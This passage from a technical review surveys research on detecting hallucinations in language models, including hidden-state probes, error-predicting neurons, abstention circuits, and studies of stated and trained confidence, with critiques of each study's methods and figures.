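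This divides errors differently from blocking attention. "Portland" would be a confabulation if the model never gave Brenda Johnston's real birthplace or expressed doubt, and "Chicago" would also be one if the model always gave it as Obama's birthplace. Blocking attention would separate the two errors, with "Portland" classed as unassociated and "Chicago" as associated.

With ten rewordings per question, 62% of errors by Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B were semantic illusions and 36% were confabulations. The share of semantic illusions probably includes lucky guesses, since a model with a 5% chance of guessing correctly on each attempt has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Simhi and colleagues used a stricter standard, six right answers out of six, and found that only about a tenth of Llama 3.1 8B's TriviaQA errors were on questions it knew. The two studies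 used different questions and prompts, but much of the difference probably comes from the definitions.

When Kim and colleagues added an instruction that allowed "I don't know", the share of confabulations fell from 36% to 4%, and expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. The models could therefore express doubt about most of the questions they had been getting wrong every time, at least under some wording. Seven uncertainty-based detectors missed half of the remaining confabulations on average, up from about a third before the change, though results varied widely between detectors.

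In Kim and colleagues' comparison, detectors that used hidden states caught more confabulations than those that relied on the model's stated doubt or on agreement between samples. This is consistent with hidden states containing information that an answer's wording does not show. But the comparison included only four hidden-state detectors, two of which also used other signals, and it did not separate familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones. It therefore doesn't show that hidden states can reveal a confident error caused by a strong association.

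## Can a probe catch invented details as they are written?

The detectors compared so far mostly scored one short answer to one question. In longer text, a single sentence can contain a correct name, a correct city and an invented date. A score for the whole sentence can't show which part is wrong, so a useful detector has to score each detail separately.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to detect invented entities while a model is writing. The probes score names, places, dates, quantities and citations rather than whole claims. An entity occupies known tokens, so a probe can score it as soon as the model writes it. Earlier fact-checking methods extracted claims from finished text and reworded them, so the claims no longer lined up with particular tokens.

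### Labelling details by web search

Obeso and colleagues used a pool of more than 20,000 prompts about specialised topics, notable people, research literature and US court cases, and told the models to include as many specifics as possible. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model with web search, then picked out the entities in each response, searched for evidence and labelled each entity as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. The researchers counted the last two groups as hallucinated.

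Some true details are labeled as hallucinations because the web has little information about them. Models learn mostly from the web, so these labels partly measure how well the training data covers a detail, as well as whether it is true.

Some of the labels are also wrong. A person who checked 50 entities agreed with 84% of the labels. When Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in reworded Wikipedia passages, the labelling system found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

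The researchers chose landmark court cases because the models often refused to describe less famous ones, and they removed refusals from the biographies. The data therefore mostly covers thinly documented details of fairly well-known subjects, not obscure subjects.

### From token scores to entity scores

The basic probe reads the hidden state $h_i$ of each token at a layer about 95% of the way through the model:

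$$p_i = \sigma(w^\top h_i + b)$$

The probe learns $w$ and $b$, and $p_i$ is its estimate that the token belongs to a hallucinated entity. A stronger version also trains LoRA adapters in the earlier layers, which changes the hidden states the probe reads.

A label covers a whole entity, but often only part of the entity is wrong. If the model writes "born in 2002" about someone born in 2003, only the last token may be an error. The training loss therefore has two parts:

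$$(1-\omega)\sum_i w_i\,\text{BCE}(y_i, p_i) \;+\; \omega\sum_s \text{BCE}\big(y_s, \max_{i\in s} p_i\big)$$

BCE is $-\log p$ when the label is "hallucinated" and $-\log(1-p)$ when it isn't. The first sum runs over all tokens, with a weight $w_i$ of 10 inside entities and 1 elsewhere. The second runs over entities and uses only the highest score in each.

Suppose the four tokens "born", "in", "20" and "02" get scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. Before weighting, the token losses add up to 6.3, mostly because the probe gave low scores to harmless words. The entity loss is only 0.1, because one high score is enough. If the date were correct, the entity loss would be 2.3, and training would push the high score down. Obeso and colleagues raised $\omega$ from 0 to 1 during training, so the probe first learned from every token and later concentrated on the most informative one.

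### The facts of *Riley v. California*

In one example, Llama 3.1 8B described the background of *Riley v. California*, a 2014 US Supreme Court case on searching phones without a warrant. The model gave the correct citation, named David Leon Riley and placed the events in San Diego. It also wrote that the shooting behind the arrest happened on 13 April 2010, that the victim was Jonathan M. Madero, and that the police seized a BlackBerry Curve 8330.

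The web search contradicted the date and the victim's name. The shooting was on 2 August 2009, and sources call the victim Webster. They mention a phone but not its model, so the BlackBerry is unconfirmed and counts as hallucinated. The probe flagged invented details like these. It also reacted to "at his residence in San Diego", which is invented but isn't really an entity.

A signal that the model is familiar with the subject would not be enough in this case. Many documents discuss the ruling, but far fewer give the date of the shooting, so text about one familiar subject can contain both densely trained and sparsely trained details.

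### Results in long and short text

Obeso and colleagues compared their probes with three measures of uncertainty. For perplexity and entropy, they used the highest value among an entity's tokens. For semantic entropy, they sampled ten continuations of the text just before the entity. The AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B were:

| Signal | Long factual answers | Long medical answers | TriviaQA | Mathematics |
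|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Basic probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

Long text can often continue in many true ways, which raises semantic entropy. For example, "the police seized Riley's" could be followed by "phone", "car" or "gun". Uncertainty measures did much better on short questions, which usually have one answer. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, plain entropy (0.94) even beat the basic probe (0.92).

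The probes also had the advantage of training on about 25,000 labelled responses, while the three other measures had no training. A probe could score well above 0.5 just by learning that exact dates and phone models are wrong more often than the names of cities. Obeso and colleagues don't report an AUROC for each kind of entity, so it's unclear how much of the 0.87 comes from such differences in error rates.

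The mathematics result is surprising because a wrong calculation is not a missing fact. It suggests that the probe also detects errors that sparse training doesn't explain. But solution length may account for part of the 0.86. A solution's score is the highest score of any token in it, so longer solutions have more chances of a high score, and models probably write longer solutions to harder problems.

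Even the better probe caught only 72% of hallucinated entities in the long factual answers, at a cutoff that wrongly flagged 10% of supported ones. Obeso and colleagues also used a probe to stop Llama 3.3 70B partway through answers to SimpleQA questions and replace those answers with abstentions. The share of questions the model answered fell from 76% to 19%, and its accuracy on those rose from 28% to 50%. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from 55% to 9%, but correct answers also fell, from 21% to 10%.

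### Detecting errors in another model's text

If the probe depended on the writing model's own uncertainty, it should fail on text that another model wrote. Obeso and colleagues tested this with five models by running each model's answers through the others and applying those models' probes. The AUROCs were typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the scores on a model's own text.

The reading model receives only the text, so most of what these probes detect must be recoverable from it. The reading model may have learned the relevant facts, or the kinds of detail that models tend to invent. Two results fit the first explanation. Probes on larger models did better on text from every model, and all the probes did worse on text by larger models, which may include true facts that a smaller reading model hasn't learned. However, larger models also had larger adapters, which may have helped their probes.

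This helps people who can see only a chatbot's text, because they could run the text through an open model and score it there. But it also makes a probe's high AUROC weak evidence that the model that wrote the text has an internal signal of gaps in its knowledge.

### A few neurons that predict errors

Another way to look for such a sign is to ask how few parts of the model are enough to predict errors. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of units called neurons, whose combined output the layer adds to the hidden state. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, measured how much each neuron contributes to that output:

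$$c_j = \frac{\lVert h^{(j)}\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

Here $h$ is the layer's combined output at a token and $h^{(j)}$ is what neuron $j$ alone would produce.

Gao and colleagues had each model answer TriviaQA questions ten times and kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. They then trained a classifier on the neurons' contributions at the answer tokens, with a penalty $\lambda\sum_j|\theta_j|$ on its weights $\theta_j$. Every non-zero weight adds to the penalty, so the classifier keeps only the neurons that help most. They call the neurons with positive weights H-Neurons. These neurons made up 0.001% to 0.035% of all neurons in six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

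The table shows the classifier's accuracy for two of the models, along with the accuracy of classifiers that used the same number of randomly chosen neurons. Half the answers in each test were hallucinations, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

| Model and neurons | TriviaQA | Biomedical questions | Invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, H-Neurons | 84% | 72% | 96% |
| Gemma 3 27B, random | 65% | 62% | 58% |
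| Llama 3.1 8B, H-Neurons | 70% | 66% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, random | 56% | 53% | 51% |

The questions about invented entities include one asking who makes the medicine "volor pri octacap". The only faithful reply is to decline or question the name, so the classifier may partly be distinguishing refusals from answers. That could explain why random neurons reached 81% on these questions in Mistral 7B. In Llama 3.1 8B, the H-Neurons did worse than guessing.

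Gao and colleagues also applied the classifiers, unchanged, to the base version of each model. The AUROC was above 0.5 for all six models on all three sets of real questions, and above 0.86 on TriviaQA for the Mistral models. In most of the models, post-training had also changed these neurons less than average. These results are good evidence that the difference arises when a model learns to predict text. Ferrando and colleagues' features for unknown names also suggest this.

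It doesn't show what the neurons respond to. Questions that a model gets wrong ten times out of ten are often about subjects that rarely appeared in its training data, so the classifier may be detecting unfamiliar subjects. Some of these errors may also come from strong but wrong associations.

### Does one detector work for every subject?

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained the same kind of classifier on six subjects and tested each one on all six, using five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The average AUROC was 0.783 on the subject a classifier had trained on and 0.563 on the others. The drop was between 0.16 and 0.29 in every model. These are the averages for classifiers trained on each subject itself and for those trained on TriviaQA:

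| Test subject | Task | Trained on same subject | Trained on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | answer a trivia question | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Law | choose the right legal holding | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Finance | judge the sentiment of a sentence | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Science | choose the right answer | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Morals | judge whether an action is acceptable | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Code | say whether code has a security flaw | 0.59 | 0.51 |

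Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that models hallucinate through different neurons in different subjects, but their six tests differ in much more than subject. Only the trivia test requires the model to state a fact in its own words. Another has it judge the tone of financial sentences, where a wrong answer isn't an invented detail. Transfer was best between law and science, at 0.70 in one direction and 0.72 in the other. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest this is because both involve structured reasoning, but they are also the only two multiple-choice tests.

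Some scores were far below 0.5. In Nemotron-Mini 4B, a classifier trained on code had an AUROC of 0.21 on moral questions. The paper takes this to mean that neurons that predict errors in one subject predict correct answers in the other, but a classifier that had only learned to recognise the word "yes" could produce the same result. Suppose 80% of a model's wrong answers about code contain "yes", compared with 20% of its right ones. Detecting "yes" gives an AUROC of 0.80. If those percentages are reversed on moral questions, the same classifier scores 0.20 there. Some test sets were also small, with as few as 26 answers.

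A fairer comparison would change the questions' subject but keep their form. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, did roughly this with Gemma 3 4B, selecting neurons separately for three sets of open questions that covered trivia, biomedicine and web searches. The trivia and biomedicine selections shared four neurons, the trivia and web search selections shared one, and the biomedicine and web search selections shared none.

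The classifiers still worked on types of questions they weren't trained on. Those trained on trivia had an AUROC of 0.81 on trivia, 0.87 on biomedicine and 0.72 on web searches. Across all six combinations of different training and test sets, AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.87. The biomedical and web-search classifiers had no neurons in common, yet each did better than chance on the other's questions (0.65 and 0.81). So two classifiers can rely on different neurons and still detect something similar.

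The likely reason is that many neurons carry overlapping information. Cavus and colleagues selected 22 neurons across the three sets, and 19 of them had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the classifier had left out. If two neurons rise and fall together, the penalty makes the classifier keep one, and a small change in the data can decide which. When the researchers resampled the training data, two selections typically shared only 45% to 69% of the neurons that appeared in either, so different lists of neurons are poor evidence of different mechanisms.

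Transfer in this study was also less useful in practice than the AUROCs suggest. The biomedical classifier ranked trivia answers better than chance (AUROC 0.63), but at its original cutoff, the average of its accuracy on right answers and its accuracy on wrong answers was 50%, the same as guessing. Anyone using it for trivia would first need labelled trivia answers to set a new cutoff.

The tests by Obeso and colleagues also suggest that the form of the training answers matters. Their probes did as well on long medical answers held out of training as on long factual answers, though the training topics included medicine. On long text, probes trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower than these probes.

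When a detector does worse on new material, the simplest explanation is that it had partly learned features of a topic or format, such as which answer option a model chooses most often or which kinds of question it tends to get wrong. The hidden states may still contain a general sign of missing support, because a classifier trained on one kind of question can learn an easier cue instead. Successful transfer would be better evidence for a general sign, but it would not link that sign to training data. Researchers would also have to check whether the detector's scores follow counts of training text, and none of these studies included such counts.

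### Changing what the probe detects

If a probe's direction helped to produce errors, moving the hidden states along it might correct them. Roy, Misra and colleagues tried this in *Detection Without Correction* (2026), using 500 TriviaQA questions and seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. They took the difference between the average hidden states for wrong and right answers and added it to the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, at six strengths and in both directions. None of the wrong answers became right in any of the models.

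This is expected for facts missing from the training data, since no shift can supply them. At best, a shift could make the model abstain, but Roy and colleagues counted only correct answers as successes.

But a result of exactly zero is surprising, because the models must have known some of the answers they got wrong, and a similar shift by Simhi and colleagues corrected some errors of that kind. The intervention may have been too weak, since Roy and colleagues changed only one token at one layer. They also don't report how often the answers changed at all or what happened to answers that were already right.

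Attempts to control the H-Neurons also had mixed results. When Gao and colleagues made them more active, the models generally became more willing to go along with false premises, misleading passages and harmful requests. The researchers suggest that the neurons promote compliance in general, and that invented answers are one result. In two other studies, switching off neurons that predict errors did not make the models more accurate. When Vaddi and Vaddi switched off the neurons they had found, the rate of wrong answers changed by only 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. When Cavus and colleagues switched theirs off in Gemma 3 4B, accuracy on trivia fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, compared with 48.2% when random neurons were switched off.

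Roy and colleagues also found that the models' output probabilities usually detected errors better than the probes did. For Qwen2.5 7B, the AUROC was 0.75 for the average probability of the answer's tokens and 0.67 for the best probe. This seems to conflict with Obeso and colleagues' results, but Roy and colleagues tested only short answers, where output probability works best, and trained each probe on at most 500 questions.

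### Estimating the risk before the answer

Unlike the output probability of an answer, a probe can give a warning before the model has written anything. The probe that Roy and colleagues applied at the end of the prompt had an AUROC of 0.63 in Qwen2.5 7B. In *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026) improved on this kind of probe by changing what it learns to predict and which tokens it reads.

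Earlier probes learned from one answer per question, marked right or wrong. Suppose a model gives the correct birthplace of an obscure painter a probability of 0.3 and spreads the rest over dozens of other towns. Its single most likely answer is correct, so the question counts as safe, although 70% of sampled answers would be wrong. Miftakhova and Zaytsev instead sampled ten answers and trained the probe to predict the share that were wrong:

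$$\hat y = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} Z_j$$

where $Z_j$ is 1 if answer $j$ is wrong and 0 if it is right. On average this equals the true risk. For the painter, it would typically be off by about 0.14, but a single label would be off by 0.7.

Their probe also learns which tokens of the prompt to concentrate on. It computes a weighted average of their hidden states,

$$\hat h = \sum_j \alpha_j h_j, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{e^{q^\top h_j}}{\sum_k e^{q^\top h_k}}$$

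where training adjusts $q$ so that informative tokens get larger weights. In a question about an obscure painter, those might be the tokens of the painter's name.

The experiments used five post-trained models with up to 9 billion parameters. On Natural Questions, probes applied before the answer had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.82, about the same as the 0.68 to 0.77 for the same kind of probe applied after the answer. Asking the models how confident they were gave 0.48 to 0.61. Predicting the share of wrong answers instead of a single label raised the AUROC by 0.01 to 0.04.

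On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the scores before the answer were lower, at 0.59 to 0.75. The benefit of the new training target is hard to judge there because two of the five models have the same score to four digits with both kinds of label.

The probe estimates the risk of error, and sparse training data is only one source of that risk. The risk is 1 both for a question that always leads the model to the same wrong association and for a question about a person it has never encountered. Miftakhova and Zaytsev trained a new probe for every model and every set of questions, so their scores don't show whether a probe trained on one kind of question would give early warning of errors on another.

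## Does the model use or report the signal itself?

Miftakhova and Zaytsev's probe estimates the risk of a wrong answer before the model starts writing, but the model may still answer as if that information weren't there. The Bielik models did this when asked about fabricated athletes. Researchers test whether a model uses such a signal by changing the signal and checking whether the model's behaviour changes too.

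### A default refusal that familiar names suppress

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Circuits are groups of internal features that activate or suppress one another. They found one that affects whether the model answers a factual question or replies that it doesn't know.

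In this circuit, "can't answer" features are active by default when a user asks a question, and they push the model towards declining. If the question names someone familiar, such as Michael Jordan, known-entity features suppress the "can't answer" features and the model answers. The "can't answer" features stay active when the name is unfamiliar. Anthropic called this result counter-intuitive, presumably because one might expect a model trained to continue text to answer by default.

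The circuit can misfire because it responds to the name rather than to the requested fact. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives the example of Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. His name can be familiar enough to suppress the refusal even if the model can't answer the question about him correctly, and the model may then make up an answer. The invented details of *Riley v. California* would fit this pattern, since the case is famous but the date of the shooting is not.

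These are case studies of particular prompts in one model, so we can't tell from them how many of its invented answers come from such misfires. The mechanism is probably not unique to Claude, because Ferrando and colleagues made Gemma refuse nearly every question by switching on its unknown-entity feature.

### Does confidence affect abstention?

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's confidence in an answer, as distinct from its familiarity with a name, affects whether it abstains. The models were GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, and members of the DeepSeek and Qwen families. The researchers turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options. In the first round, the models had to choose an option, and the researchers recorded the probability of that option, rescaled to match accuracy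 on other questions. In the second round, the models could also abstain. The prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one.

GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions, and it abstained less often when its first-round confidence $c$ had been higher. The fitted relationship is roughly

$$P(\text{abstain}) \approx \sigma\big(4.87\,(0.77 - c)\big)$$

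The chance of abstaining fell from 73% at a confidence of 0.57 to 50% at 0.77, and was still 27% at 0.97. Confidence predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty, its topic or how easily a search could find relevant text.

Even so, much of the variation in abstention had causes other than confidence. GPT-4o's confidence had an AUROC of 0.90 for correctness. If the scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, declining the 57% of questions with the lowest confidence should have left about 94% of the remaining answers right. In fact, 69% were right, only slightly more than the 64% when it had to answer every question.

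To test for a causal effect, Kumaran and colleagues changed Gemma's hidden states. They picked 25 correct answers for which the best option was much more probable than abstaining, and 25 for which the two were close. They took the difference between the two groups' average hidden states as a direction, then added it to or subtracted it from the hidden states on 500 other questions. The shifts were at most 6% of the size of the hidden state, whereas Ferrando and colleagues had used shifts about twice the size of the hidden state.

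With no shift, Gemma abstained on 28% of the questions. The strongest shift towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest towards high confidence lowered it to 7%. A small internal change can therefore move the model between answering and abstaining.

It is less clear that the change was in confidence. The researchers chose the two groups by comparing an answer's probability with the probability of abstaining, so the direction may partly represent willingness to abstain. They also calculated that 67% of the effect came from probability moving between the abstention option and the real options. But Gemma always picked its most probable option, so almost any change in how often it abstained would require probability to move between these options.

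Gemma got 59% of the questions it answered right with the strongest low-confidence shift, and 54% with the strongest high-confidence shift. These figures imply that about half of the extra answers were right. Gemma's confidence was already a weak predictor of correctness on these questions (AUROC 0.62), so acting on it could not have made the answers much more reliable.

In the last round, the prompt told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a threshold $T$, which ranged from 0 to 100%. For GPT-4o, the threshold at which it abstained half the time was about

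$$T_{50} = 1.80\,c - 97.6$$

with $c$ in percent. At 80% confidence it already abstained half the time when the threshold was 46%, so it was much more cautious than the instruction required. The values of $c$ come from the first round, when abstaining wasn't an option. They still predicted abstention at this stage, which is better evidence that confidence in the answer matters, though it is only a correlation.

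Given the same prompt, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues then tried 20 rewordings and used the one that produced the most abstentions at a threshold of 100%. The wording of the instruction can therefore affect whether a model acts on its confidence.

### Components that favour answering or abstaining

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers or abstains. They tested ten post-trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on questions that have no definitive answer, questions about a passage that lacks the answer, and multi-step questions with a necessary document removed. Each set also contained questions that the models could answer.

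They measured a model's preference before it wrote anything. A logit is the raw score from which a model computes a token's probability. Nguyen and colleagues listed the tokens that can begin a phrase such as "Don't know" or "Insufficient evidence", and compared the highest logit in this list, $z_{a}$, with the highest logit of any other token, $z_{c}$:

$$\Delta = z_{c} - z_{a}$$

A positive $\Delta$ means the model leans towards answering. In one example, Qwen 3.5 4B had a $\Delta$ of 3.25 on an unanswerable question, so the best opening for an answer was about 26 times as probable as the best opening for an abstention. In 97.6% of cases, the sign of $\Delta$ matched whether the models then answered or abstained.

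$\Delta$ was usually lower for unanswerable questions, with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it was still positive for 27% of them. Nguyen and colleagues describe these cases as a failure of control, not of knowledge. The AUROC alone doesn't establish that, because a signal can be present for most unanswerable questions but missing for exactly those the model wrongly answers.

Next they looked for the components responsible. $\Delta$ is approximately a sum of contributions from the model's attention heads and from the blocks of neurons in each layer, so they gave each of these components an adjustable setting between off and on. They trained the settings to widen the gap in $\Delta$ between answerable and unanswerable questions, while pushing every setting first toward on and then toward off. Most settings moved in the direction they were pushed. The components whose settings did not, typically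 about 5% of the total, form what they call the commit-abstain circuit.

Nguyen and colleagues call components that stayed on "commitment-promoting" and those that stayed off "abstention-promoting". The commitment-promoting components were concentrated in earlier layers. They attribute unsupported answers to a preference for answering that builds up early, which the later push towards abstaining is often too weak to reverse.

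Their interventions only partly support these names. Multiplying the output of the abstention-promoting components by up to three cut answers to unanswerable questions from 30% to 20%, but it also raised refusals of answerable ones from 32% to 42%. Amplifying the commitment-promoting components had the opposite effects. But removing them also made the models answer more, switching 32% of decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3% the other way. The AUROC of $\Delta$ fell by 0.17, compared with 0.07 when the researchers removed random components. These components may be better described as carrying information that separates answerable from unanswerable questions.

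The best evidence that the models contain information they don't use comes from a small classifier that reads the circuit's contributions separately. It judged answerability correctly 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the sign of $\Delta$. It had the advantage of training on labelled questions, but classifiers trained the same way on random components reached only 69%. On two sets of questions it hadn't trained on, the circuit classifier still beat the sign of $\Delta$ by about 7 points on average.

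However, these results don't show what happens with facts that appear rarely in the training data. Whether a supplied passage contains an answer is unrelated to that frequency, and Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to answerable questions. A late, weak push towards abstaining might also explain why models invent birthdays, but nobody has tested that with this method.

### Training a model to act on low probability

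When a model's confidence has too little effect on its behaviour, developers can try to strengthen that effect. In *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) did this without using information about which answers were right. They ran six models on 700 short factual questions and ranked the answers by average log-probability. They then fine-tuned each model to reply "I'm not sure" to the questions whose answers ranked lowest and to repeat its own answers to the rest.

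The table shows results on 700 new questions. The last two columns are calculated from the reported rates, on the assumption that the models answered every question before training.

| Model | Wrong answers before | Questions answered after | Wrong answers after | Right per 100 questions, before | Right per 100 questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 70.7% | 19% | 38.5% | 29 | 12 |
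| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.4% | 28% | 17.1% | 41 | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.5% | 38% | 16.4% | 56 | 32 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 75.9% | 8% | 28.6% | 24 | 6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 66.0% | 9% | 18.5% | 34 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.9% | 19% | 17.9% | 42 | 16 |

The remaining answers were much more reliable, but all the models also stopped giving many of their right answers, and the Qwen models stopped giving well over half. The researchers had set these abstention rates to match those of a second method, which trained each model to abstain on the questions it had got wrong. They detected no difference in error rates between the two methods, but with 700 questions they could have missed a small one.

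No person or thing appeared in both the training and test questions, so the models could not have just memorised which names to decline. They must have learned to abstain based on something the new questions shared with the old ones. This could plausibly be a familiarity signal, since errors were far more common for obscure subjects. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B was wrong on 89% of the questions in the least popular quarter and 32% in the most popular.

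When a model gives a wrong answer with high probability, the method trains it to repeat that answer rather than decline. Asaria and colleagues report that 36% of all questions received a wrong answer too confident for the signal to flag. That figure must come from a setting with far fewer abstentions than in the table, where at most 7% of all questions received a wrong answer. But it shows that lowering the abstention rate to recover more right answers also lets through more wrong ones.

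### Confidence stated in words

Most users never see a model's output probabilities, so the confidence it states may be their only guide to whether it is right. After the first round, Kumaran and colleagues also showed each model its own answer and asked it to rate the chance that the answer was right, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The ratings predicted abstention in all four models even after the researchers accounted for output probability, but they were worse than output probability at separating right answers from wrong ones. The correlation between the two measures was only 0.3 to 0.4, so stated confidence can contain information that output probability doesn't.

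Studies disagree widely about how well a model's confidence predicts whether its answers are correct. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) found that models were more confident when they were wrong. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) found that stated confidence predicted correct answers very well. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) tested Apple's roughly 3-billion-parameter language model for phones and laptops and found that its stated confidence was almost useless.

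| Study | Models | Questions | AUROC of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mason and Anand | four open families | real facts, invented subjects, unknowable matters | 0.28 to 0.36 |
| Meyer and colleagues | DeepSeek Flash | 99 from TriviaQA | 0.96 |
| Meyer and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5 | the same 99 | 0.94 |
| Pandey and colleagues | Apple's on-device model | TriviaQA, free-form answers | 0.53 |
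| Pandey and colleagues | Apple's on-device model | about 2,900 from TriviaQA and an exam | 0.47 |
| Pandey and colleagues | three other small models | the same 2,900 | 0.47 to 0.52 |

The type of question probably explains much of the low result. Mason and Anand included common facts, true but odd facts (wombat droppings are cube-shaped), and questions about things they had made up, such as a medical syndrome or a conference talk. Stated confidence was moderate for the real facts and highest for the plausible inventions. A model that treats an invented syndrome as real may describe it in a confident tone and give its answer a high confidence rating. TriviaQA does not deliberately include questions about invented things.

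An AUROC of 0.28 also means that stated confidence carried information, because reversing the scores would give 0.72. Reversing them would be unreliable in practice, since it would fail on ordinary trivia. Mason and Anand give no sample size for these AUROCs and few details of how they asked for confidence, so the result needs independent confirmation.

The high figures from Meyer and colleagues are based on very few errors. DeepSeek Flash got nine of the 99 questions wrong and Claude Sonnet 5 got eight, so moving a single error from the bottom of the ranking to the top would lower the AUROC by 0.11 or more. The researchers checked by hand every answer that was automatically marked wrong, reclassified four of DeepSeek's and three of Claude's as right, and dropped a disputed question about the origin of French fries. These corrections look reasonable, but the result depends partly on them,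 because confident answers wrongly marked as errors would have lowered the original AUROC.

Another test used 100 claims from short biographies, and DeepSeek gave a separate confidence for each. Its confidence averaged 0.92 for claims that Wikipedia supported and 0.83 for the five that Wikipedia contradicted. The gap is much smaller than a reader would want, though five false claims are too few to estimate it precisely.

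Differences between models probably matter too. Pandey and colleagues also used TriviaQA, so the type of question can't explain the whole gap between their results and those of Meyer and colleagues. Apple's model stated about 99% confidence almost every time, so nearly all its answers were tied, which keeps the AUROC near 0.5. Three other models of similar size did no better, and Miftakhova and Zaytsev got only 0.48 to 0.61 when they asked models with up to 9 billion parameters. The two models that did well are much more capable, but they also differ from the small ones in post-training, so the comparison doesn't show that size is the reason.

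Apple's model contained more information about its errors than its stated confidence revealed. Pandey and colleagues sampled five answers to each TriviaQA question and found that agreement among them separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.53 for stated confidence. A reader who saw only one answer would have had little evidence of whether it was right. A classifier that used 15 visible features of confident answers, such as length, hedging and stated confidence, had an AUROC of only 0.55.

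For the more capable models, by contrast, stated confidence had a much higher AUROC than agreement with three further samples, which scored 0.77 for DeepSeek and 0.79 for Claude. DeepSeek repeated four of its nine errors in all three samples, and Claude repeated two of its eight, but their stated confidence was apparently lower for at least some of these repeated errors.

Stated confidence also changes with the wording of the request. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and varied how they asked for the probability that it was right, using equivalent questions such as how likely it was to be wrong. The scores changed by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and 4% to 9% of answers crossed a cutoff of 0.8, so the phrasing alone could change whether a user with that cutoff acts on an answer.

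Mason and Anand argue that these problems are unavoidable for anyone who sees only a model's text. They give the example of a question asking what Dr Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. An honest model should describe the conclusion if the study exists and abstain if it doesn't. A model that receives only the question will respond the same way in both cases, so it can't be honest in both.

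The proof is valid, but it holds the model fixed while the facts change. If many documents had discussed the study, they would have been in the training data and the model would have different parameters. Researchers have to measure whether those parameters lead to different text. The argument is much stronger for a study that appeared in only one or two documents, because a model trained on them might be almost the same as one trained without them.

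### Training models to predict their own accuracy

Training alone might be enough to improve a model's confidence statements. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten models to predict whether they would answer multiple-choice questions correctly, then examined what the models learned to detect. The models came from the Qwen, Llama, Phi and Mistral families and had roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, with four or ten options each.

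For every question, the researchers calculated two quantities from the original model's probabilities. Accuracy was the probability of the correct option. Output consistency measured how concentrated the probabilities were, whichever option they favoured:

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\log M}$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy over the $M$ options. It is 0 when all the options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability.

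Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01. Its consistency is 0.88 whichever option is correct, but its accuracy on that question is 0.97 if the favoured option is correct and 0.01 if another is. A confidence score that only follows consistency therefore can't distinguish the two cases.

The researchers added LoRA adapters and a probe to each model and trained them to predict accuracy from the question and its options, before the model answered. They tested on whole topics left out of training. Before training, the models stated their confidence as a number, and its correlation with accuracy averaged only 0.04. After training, the correlation for the probe's predictions was 0.73. Some of this improvement may come from using a probe instead of a stated number, rather than from the training.

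The trained scores tracked different things depending on the questions. On medical topics left out of training, Qwen3.5 9B's scores correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model gave high scores to many questions on which it consistently chose a wrong option. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing among four options, although its actual accuracy was often lower. Across the science and medical tests, the correlation with accuracy was on average 0.12 lower than the correlation with consistency.

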